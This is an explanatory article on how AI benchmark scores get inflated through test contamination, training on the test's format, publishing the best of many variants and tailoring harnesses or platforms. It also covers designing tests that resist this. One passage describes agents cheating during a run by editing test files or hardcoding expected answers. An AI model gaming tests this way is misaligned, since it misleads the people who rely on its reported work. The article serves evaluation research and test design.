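# Benchmark gaming and overfitting in AI evaluations, and how to design tests that resist them

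## What a benchmark score claims and what gaming means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. In software benchmarks, a system writes or repairs code, and its score is usually the share of tasks on which the result passes a set of tests. Benchmark gaming means deliberately raising the score without a matching improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Scores can also be distorted in other ways, many of them accidental. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies from the decade to 2024 and listed gaming among nine reasons for caution, alongside vague definitions of what a test measures and commercial pressure on those who report results.

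### From specification to score

The smallest coding benchmarks test single functions. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, each with a short description, the opening line of a Python function and hidden unit tests that call the finished function and check its output. SWE-bench gives the system a snapshot of a whole open-source repository and a bug report from GitHub, and the system must write a patch that passes the project's own tests. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* places the two near opposite ends of the range of coding benchmarks, although people cite both as measures of "coding".

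App-building benchmarks start from an empty directory. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) has 100 written specifications, each describing an app, such as a habit tracker or an internal tool for approving purchases, in the voice of a user who cannot program. A language model drafted each specification together with 6 to 23 workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. Human reviewers then edited the drafts and checked line by line that each specification covered everything its workflows test.

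The model under test works inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, retry rules and other software around it. Here the harness supplies a terminal, a browser, a database and dummy email and payment services. It also prescribes the web frameworks and allows five hours per app. A second AI agent scores the finished app by opening it in a browser and clicking through each workflow. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, so one failed step is enough to fail any workflow with fewer than ten steps. An app's accuracy is the percentage of its workflows that pass, or zero if the app will not start. The model's score is its mean accuracy over the 50 apps in the test half of the set.

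People choose each of these rules, and their choices affect the score. When Tran and colleagues compared evaluators on the same steps, agreement between pairs ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) checks copies of 54 existing websites and Android apps against 1,446 written requirements. In *From Prompt to Product* (2025), human raters compared finished apps side by side for looks, ease of use and trust.

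Evaluation companies such as Vals AI, which built Vibe Code Bench with a co-author at MIT, run some of these tests, and university groups run others. Model developers run public benchmarks on their own models and publish the results in technical reports. They also use the scores internally to decide which training methods to keep. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes managers who pick the model at the top of a leaderboard and make a team use it without trying it on the team's own work. Benchmarks also matter to regulators because, under the EU AI Act, they help to establish whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. As Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate*, a product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot, but a regulator often needs public evidence before release, from companies that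 have every reason to optimise for whatever threshold the rule sets.

### What the number stands for

When a coding system builds the 50 apps in a test set, readers of its score infer that it can do other tasks of the same kind. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the most ambitious version of this inference, that success on a finite set of tasks shows general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

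Some evidence suggests that benchmark labels don't reliably identify separate abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The study covered only single-turn tasks, so it does not bear directly on systems that work for hours on an app. Still, it is a reason to limit claims based on a benchmark score to tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those in the test.

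Even the narrow claim can fail, and it helps to write an observed score $S$ as a sum:

$$S = G + B + N$$

$G$ is general ability, here meaning only the system's expected average score on fresh tasks of that kind. $B$ is the benchmark-specific gain, the part of the score that disappears on fresh tasks. $N$ is noise from chance differences between runs and in which tasks the makers picked. Suppose a new version of a system moves from 50 to 62 on a public benchmark, but only from 50 to 55 on newly written tasks of equal difficulty. Noise aside, 5 points of the increase on the public benchmark are general and 7 are benchmark-specific.

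Published error bars cover only the noise. On Vibe Code Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.8% with a standard error of 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.6% with a standard error of 4.4. The 4.2-point gap is smaller than either standard error, so their order could easily be due to chance. Adding tasks would reduce that uncertainty but would not change $B$. A model that had memorised working solutions to all 50 apps would score 100% with a standard error of zero.

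*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum in a statistical model fitted to about 30,000 agent runs. It writes the capability of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as $u_m + u_{bm}$, with noise added separately. The first term should persist on other benchmarks, while the second is specific to this one. The second term is broader than $B$, though, because it also includes real differences in skill. For example, a model that is better at scientific code than at web navigation would have such a term even if nothing distorted its scores.

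### Contamination, overfitting, gaming and cheating

A benchmark task might be based on a bug report for an open-source calendar library in which events that repeat every year on 29 February disappear in non-leap years. The system has to fix the code, and hidden tests check a few dates.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their answers or close variants of either in the training data. For example, a test may ask a model to fix a bug that a library's maintainers fixed three years ago. If the model's developer collected their patch along with much of the rest of GitHub, the model can write it out from memory. Eriksson and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved the problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones.

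Overfitting means tuning a system to a benchmark's particular tasks, on purpose or not, in a way that does not improve its performance on other tasks. Suppose a developer tries forty versions of a system prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. That version happens to tell the system to look at date-handling files first, which helps on this benchmark because many of its tasks come from a calendar library, but does not help elsewhere.

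How much counts as overfitting depends on how broadly one defines "tasks of this kind". JetBrains trained code models, each on a single type of task from the Django web framework, such as filling in a missing method from its description. Every model improved on unseen tasks of its own type, but on the other Django tasks and a separate set of programming-contest problems, the gains were weak or scores fell. The improvement is real for a team that wants Django methods filled in, but most of it is benchmark-specific for anyone who reads the score as a measure of coding ability.

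Gaming by the makers is deliberate. They read the public task list and add a rule to the harness that detects the calendar library and gives the model a hint about leap years.

When cheating happens during a run, the system itself does it, and its makers may not know. The agent might edit the test file so that every test passes, or write code that returns the expected answer for the tested dates without fixing the bug.

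A reader of a score can treat the four cases alike, because $B$ is just as large whether or not anyone planned it. Koyejo notes that when developers train toward a test's type of task to different degrees, this "is not cheating and still distorts the ranking". A buyer can therefore discount a suspicious score without accusing anyone, and needs less evidence than an accuser would. Intent still matters for blame, and how a score arose can matter for prediction, since an agent that edits the tests in an evaluation may also edit a customer's tests. That is a finding about the agent's conduct, to be considered alongside the corrected score.

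### Why a platform is harder to judge than a model

Platforms such as Replit and Bolt bundle one or more models with templates, tools and hosting to turn a plain-language request into working software. When a platform produces a good booking app for a hairdresser, the model may have designed it, or the platform may have started from a booking template and changed the name and colours. Both are legitimate ways to serve a customer, but the template makes it harder to infer ability from the score. It raises the result on every booking app in the test, and a buyer with an unusual request learns almost nothing from that.

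Benchmark designers can hold the surroundings fixed, as Tran and colleagues did by giving every model the same harness and web frameworks, or they can test the whole product, as *From Prompt to Product* did with Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio. The results answer different questions. Hardy and colleagues put numbers on the difference with a reliability coefficient:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

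Here $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance that reflects real differences among the things being ranked, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance that can reorder them for irrelevant reasons. A value near 1 means that the order would hold under new conditions. A lucky fit between a model and its harness counts as a real difference when ranking complete systems, but as error when ranking models. Across 22 benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Adding similar tasks, even without limit, would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the ranking needs a greater variety of harnesses.

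So a platform's score can be a sound basis for ranking that version of the platform even when it is a poor guide to how much any one part contributed. Versions also don't last long. Microsoft says harnesses sometimes change several times a day. High reliability is not evidence that a test is free of contamination, either. Hardy and colleagues estimate reliability from results on the benchmarks themselves, so a system that benefits from contamination on all of a benchmark's tasks will rank high there very reliably.

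### Goodhart's law, and why benchmarks have worked anyway

The standard explanation for why benchmark scores become unreliable comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The blunter version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is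 from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be real and still depend on the arrangements in force when somebody collected the data. For example, a model's score on a set of GitHub bugs may have been a fair guide to its skill at repairs while nobody was training for those bugs. Once sales depend on the score, developers start to train for those bugs.

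By this logic machine learning should have gone badly wrong, since the field published its test sets and competed on them for decades. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, examines this puzzle in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). In a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine summarizes his view as that they are broken but fixable. In an essay on the institute's site, he concedes nearly everything the critics say but defends the rankings that benchmarks produce. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models does, to a surprising degree. Researchers built a deliberately messy substitute for ImageNet, the image-recognition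 benchmark that dominated the 2010s, and when they trained the leading designs of that era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

In the best-known test of this kind, which Koyejo cites, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet in 2019. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The new images were also harder, so benchmark-specific gains don't account for the whole drop.

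The sum from earlier makes it fairly clear how Goodhart and Hardt can both be right. For two systems,

$$S_1 - S_2 = (G_1 - G_2) + (B_1 - B_2) + (N_1 - N_2)$$

If both models have gained equally from the benchmark, the two $B$ terms cancel, so the order is correct even though each score is too high. ImageNet models came close to this because they learned from the same training images and their makers competed on the same public test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) states that rankings are stable only when all the models have the same training data.

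Today's language models do not meet that condition, as Hardt says. Outsiders do not know what each model was trained on, and a worse model may score higher because it was trained more heavily for the test. His essay adds that on leaderboards that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. JetBrains found that Qwen-2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct beat Qwen3-32B at completing Django code but lost to it on SWE-bench, another coding test.

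Rankings on new agent benchmarks can still stay nearly the same when the tasks change. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 24 entries on public tasks and on held-out tasks, which the systems and their makers cannot see before scoring. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two orderings, was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one selection of tasks, but weaker evidence about Goodhart's law, because developers had had little time to train toward the new benchmark.

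Koyejo calls the two uses compass and certificate. A developer using a score as a compass, to check whether this month's version beats last month's, can tolerate inflated scores as long as the inflation stays constant. A regulator deciding whether a system is fit for release needs a certificate, so the score itself must be accurate. The same is true for a buyer who wants to know how many apps in a hundred will work. Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data before the test. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but someone comparing two closed app-building platforms usually can't train the models further. For that buyer, both the scores and the ranking can still be distorted, and any protection has to come from the design of the test.

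## How a score can rise without a general gain

A system's makers can raise its score without a matching general gain mainly by training it on leaked test material, training it on tasks that closely resemble the test's, publishing the best of many variants, or tailoring the harness or platform to the test. An agent can also raise its own score during a run by fitting its code to the tests it can see or by finding the answers. None of this requires bad faith. Most of it starts as something a competent developer does anyway, so it is hard to say where legitimate improvement ends.

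### Leaked test material

Training data from the web can contain a benchmark's files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that work through its tasks. According to *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, in February 2026 after frontier models reproduced its reference patches word for word.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how leaked copies of a test affect scores. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require full written solutions. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, which made up roughly 2% of the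 largest model's training text, scores jumped to the ceiling.

The models had learned only the text. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, accuracy dropped to 0.04% or less, the level of models that had never seen the test. But models this small can hardly solve MATH problems, so the experiment was unlikely to detect any general learning from the copies.

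Memorisation begins well before the score shows it. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds the reference solution, and fitted it with a standard scaling law:

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on training, $R$ is the number of copies, and $E(R)$ is the floor the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies. A single copy brought the loss of nearly all the models below the floor for no copies. So if the fitted curve holds at all scales, one leaked copy lowers the loss more than any amount of extra computation would, but leaves the score about the same.

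Randomness in a model's output can also disrupt its recall of a memorised solution. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. If a model picks the memorised token 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution exactly, but only a 2% chance of reproducing a 400-token one. This suggests that word-for-word recall is a bigger threat to benchmarks that ask for short patches than to those that ask for whole apps, although an app can still contain long memorised passages.

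Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the questions were paraphrased and by 7.0 when they described their subject indirectly. These drops are weak evidence of contamination (test questions appearing in the training data), because indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone, and GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, gained 8.9 points on them. The study's tables also give two different averages for the original questions, 61.5% and 66.0%.

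Reworded copies of test items in the training data can raise a score more than exact copies, and they are much harder for developers to remove. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that differ in text from a test item but teach a model everything it needs to solve that item. They call training on such items soft contamination. In one example, the test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function someone else wrote for the same job, with different names and a different method.

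Researchers searched the training data for the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They covered all the data for the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier text, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a language model judged the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one reworded duplicate, and so did 76% of the Codeforces problems. Developers' usual filters mostly look for shared strings of text. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for Codeforces. All the filters together removed 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

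The search also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reported results, appeared word for word in the model's training data. The team has since fixed the leak.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues then split each benchmark in half. They trained an Olmo 3 model on exact or reworded copies of one half, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items from both halves. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, given as ranges where they tried several kinds of rewording. MuSR consists of reasoning problems in story form, such as murder mysteries.

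| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworded copies: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points even on problems it had not trained on, while its accuracy on a second set of detective stories stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain covers the benchmark's unseen items but not related benchmarks. The second set is a poor control, though, because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it and guessing would give 24%. The results also vary a lot between benchmarks. Training on reworded problems did not help on ZebraLogic, and one version of the rewording lowered the score by more than 8 points. On MBPP, it raised accuracy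 on the half of the problems left out of training. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have become somewhat better at Python.

A second experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied that rate to MuSR by putting four reworded copies of each of 125 problems into a set of 10,000 examples, 5% of the set in total. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than the same models did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse during training.

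So publishing half of a benchmark and holding back the other half gives a test designer little protection. Such a model would probably also do better on new items from the same generator. As with JetBrains' Django models, how much of the gain counts as benchmark-specific depends on how broad an ability the score is taken to measure.

Training on the test's own tasks, or on rewordings made from them, is unacceptable even if the developer doesn't know about it. But a function that flattens a list appears in many tutorials, and a model that learns it there is learning to program. For easy tasks, soft contamination overlaps so much with ordinary programming lessons that no filter could separate the two, so the designer's only practical option is to choose tasks that tutorials do not cover.

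### Training on tasks of the same shape

A developer can remove every leaked item and still train for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Developers do it when they add question-and-answer exercises to the early training data, rewrite web text in that form, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. The model gets practice with the test's format, such as picking one of four lettered options or working through a sum to a final number.

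They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, about when technical reports began to describe such practices. Newer models also tend to use more computation, so they fitted an equation that separates the two effects:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

In a study of 56 models, newer models outscored older ones trained with equal computation by an estimated 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 maths problems. The advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

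Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training only to older models, which gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. The second used ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, where newer models had no lead under the usual scoring method, which checks which answer the model finds the most probable continuation of the question. When the same questions were presented as lettered multiple choice, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorising the questions would have helped under both methods, so the lead must come mostly from practice with the format.

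Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this as malpractice, which seems reasonable, because a model must be able to answer in the requested form to be useful, and it learns to do so through practice. But Koyejo points out that rankings are distorted when some models have had more practice than others.

Chatbot Arena, a later case, is a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The Arena data brought no gain on MMLU, where the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

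In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly objects that a language model, not human voters, judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result does not measure performance on the live leaderboard. A flat MMLU score also does not rule out a real improvement in conversation, because MMLU tests knowledge. Still, the experiment shows how much a model can gain on a test from data of the same kind, and developers have very unequal access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old requests also help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

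Developers of agents now train on tasks that closely resemble agent benchmarks, and some check those tasks for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line. It looks for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is a careful check for leaks, but it cannot show how much of a higher score comes from familiarity with the form of the tasks.

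The same could happen with app-building benchmarks, though no documented case has come to light. A language model drafted the specifications in Vibe Code Bench, so a developer could ask a similar model for ten thousand more, together with workflows, and train on those. If real customers write specifications like these, the product improves. But if the generated specifications share patterns that customers' specifications lack, such as always starting with an account page, the trained model learns those patterns too, which helps it mainly on the test.

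### Choosing the best of many variants

Test results can influence a system without entering its training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated scoring against the same held-out set as a separate way this can happen. Developers learn a little about the test from each score, and when they keep the best-scoring variant, they also keep whatever part of its score came from chance.

Suppose that a developer has ten variants of a system, all of which would solve 70% of an endless supply of tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is

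$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 2.05 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The developer can therefore expect to publish about 73.2% for a system whose true score is 70%. Testing more variants or using a smaller benchmark increases the gap. The right-hand column below uses a standard error of 4.7 points, which Tran and colleagues reported for GPT-5.3-Codex on the 50 test apps of Vibe Code Bench.

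| Equally good variants | Standard errors above the truth | Expected excess, 500 tasks | Expected excess, 50 apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points | 10.6 points |

Independence is a strong assumption, and these figures are high for variants of a single system, which tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Say that all ten variants always solve the same 300 tasks, always fail another 100, and have an even chance on each of the remaining 100. Their true score is still 70%, but only the last 100 tasks can separate them. The standard deviation of that part is 1 point, so the expected excess falls from 3.2 points to 1.5. More generally, if $\rho$ is the correlation between the variants' errors and $a_k$ is the number of standard errors in the table, the excess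 is

$$a_k \, s \, \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

Noise is as likely to lower a single submission's score as to raise it. But when the highest-scoring of several variants is selected, noise raises its score on average. This gain is specific to the benchmark and disappears on fresh tasks. Rerunning the selected variant on the same 500 tasks removes the part of the gain that came from lucky attempts, but not the part that came from the variant happening to suit those tasks.

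The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena. Its leaderboard gives each model a strength $\pi$ such that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, and converts the strengths into points. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many unreleased variants there and publish only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the Arena's separate image leaderboard.

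"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test in which researchers entered two identical copies of one model on LMArena's leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits noise of that size.

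The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that the size depends on a spread the researchers chose, so the simulation is no guide to the real effect. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. The excess grows with fewer votes. It would be about 21 points for the best of 27 equal variants if each had error margins as wide as those of the identical copies, which is more than the gap between those copies, where four other models ranked.

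Unlike a fixed benchmark, the Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually reduces the effect of luck on its score. LMArena also said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable when the variants really differ.

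Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the Arena's first replies avoided the main issue. If a company can quietly withdraw dozens of weaker results, it has an incentive to keep submitting, and readers never learn how many attempts a score took. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, want the Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Companies can also collect training data through private variants. When the researchers increased their variants from one to three, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

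Developers ordinarily try many variants, but the score they publish is misleading if it is also the score they used to pick the winner. They can avoid this by scoring the winner again on tasks that played no part in the choice. If they cannot, they can report how many variants they tried, so that readers can use the table above to judge whether a 3-point lead is meaningful.

### Tailoring the harness or platform

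The tested system may differ from the one customers get. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Tuning a model for conversation is fine, but publishing its score under the name of a product without that tuning is misleading, even if every vote was honest.

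Changes to the harness, the software around a model, are harder to judge because a model always needs one. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep working.

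OpenAI had argued for both features in July 2026. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported that turning on these two API settings had tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the settings on, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The harness had a similarly large effect on the next model's scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Across reasoning settings, Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while every score with the adapter was at least 96.7%. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

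In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so with the adapter, and Faisal stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it needed this special setup. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

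This is probably not gaming. The adapter only lets the model keep what it has already worked out, which should help with any long task. It adds no knowledge of the games or code for solving them, and OpenAI's customers can turn on the same settings. ARC Prize ran the tests itself, on games it does not publish, and labels the two kinds of result separately. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because the model solved the puzzles in both cases. Under the Standard harness, it had to work with much of its memory missing.

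GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's preferred memory system, so anyone who compares that with another company's Standard score is comparing results from two different tests. OpenAI encouraged this mistake in September, when its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% in its opening paragraph without naming the harness there. The 70.3% is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the 100% is more informative for a customer who will use the retained reasoning and compaction.

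By contrast, it would be gaming to add a hint to the harness about how the rotating parts behave in one of the games, because the score would rise in that game and nowhere else. A useful check is whether the same change would help with tasks that nobody had seen when the makers introduced it. General tools pass this check, but they still change what the score measures. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote a small program to solve mazes and another to predict the movements of guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

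The design of the harness can also affect how much a platform's score depends on its model. Zhang and colleagues ran three combinations of models in one complex harness for reviewing code, and each combination found 35.0% of the known problems. In a simpler harness that sends the code to the model in a single pass, the share varied by 15.4 percentage points across four combinations.

CodeReviewBench, built by Zhang and colleagues, counts how often developers on GitHub act on the suggestions of AI review tools. To raise a score dishonestly, a vendor would have to change the behaviour of thousands of independent developers or find a way around them. The researchers list five ways a vendor might try, which they call plausible, but they do not accuse any vendor of using them. The last column of the table is reasoning about app-building platforms, for which no documented cases are known.

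| Route | Defence in CodeReviewBench | Possible counterpart for an app-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor deploys the tool mainly where developers accept almost everything. | The benchmark counts at most 50 code changes per author, project and tool. Stricter filters require several contributors. | The company enters only benchmarks that suit its templates. |
| A vendor words suggestions so that the AI judge easily matches them to later edits. | Researchers compare several judge models and a second scoring method, and human experts check samples. | The platform lays out pages for the browser agent that clicks through them, at the expense of human users. |
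| A vendor floods developers with trivial suggestions. | Ignored suggestions lower the tool's precision. | The platform adds many standard features in the hope that some match hidden workflows. |
| Someone sets up projects that use a rival's tool and ignores its advice. | The same cap applies, and a stricter filter removes one-person projects. | Where people vote on finished apps, someone organises votes against a rival. |
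| A vendor improves the tool only while a measurement is under way. | The benchmark collects data every day and looks for sudden shifts. | The platform sends requests to a stronger model during the test. |

The defences are sensible but leave gaps. Across 11 tools, the benchmark's precision scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the judgement of human experts, so a tool can do noticeably better with the automatic judge than with people. Two of the researchers disclose that they work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks. However, benchmarks published by vendors are often worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which the company DeepSource found that every vendor that publishes a code-review benchmark comes first in its own.

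Platforms have three more ways to tailor themselves to a test, and these too are inferred from how the products work. One is to add starter templates. Some templates, such as one for booking, serve many customers. But if a platform's makers read a benchmark's public task list and add templates for a habit tracker and a purchase-approval tool, the score rises on those apps while few customers notice any difference.

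A platform can also raise its score by being tailored to a benchmark's fixed technology stack. It could come with tested code, including a login page and checkout, for exactly the web frameworks and dummy services that Vibe Code Bench uses. This would be a legitimate benefit to customers who use the same frameworks. But the score would be too optimistic for a customer with an old database and a different payment provider, even though every app in the test worked.

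Prompt rewriting is the hardest method to spot. Many products expand a short request into a detailed plan before the model sees it, which can help a customer who forgot to mention passwords. But if the makers have learned from earlier rounds that the hidden workflows usually include editing a comment and signing out, they can add both to every plan. The apps improve slightly, and customers may even like the additions, but the platform is now building apps to fit the test's checklist instead of the request. A tester could check for this by requesting an app without comments or accounts and seeing whether they appear anyway.

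## Writing culturally specific canary requirements

A canary requirement is an unusual but legitimate requirement that a tester includes in a task so that a system that reuses a stock solution, instead of working from the request, makes a visible mistake. Evaluators also use the word "canary" for three other devices. A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data, or recognise them if a model reproduces the marker. A canary token is a secret value in the test environment that an honest solver has no reason to read. An unpassable case is a test case that no honest solution can pass, so a pass is a sign of cheating or a leak.

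Strings, tokens and unpassable cases help detect leaks and cheating. A canary requirement also works on a platform that has broken no rule but produces much the same booking app for every client.

### Why local rules expose stock solutions

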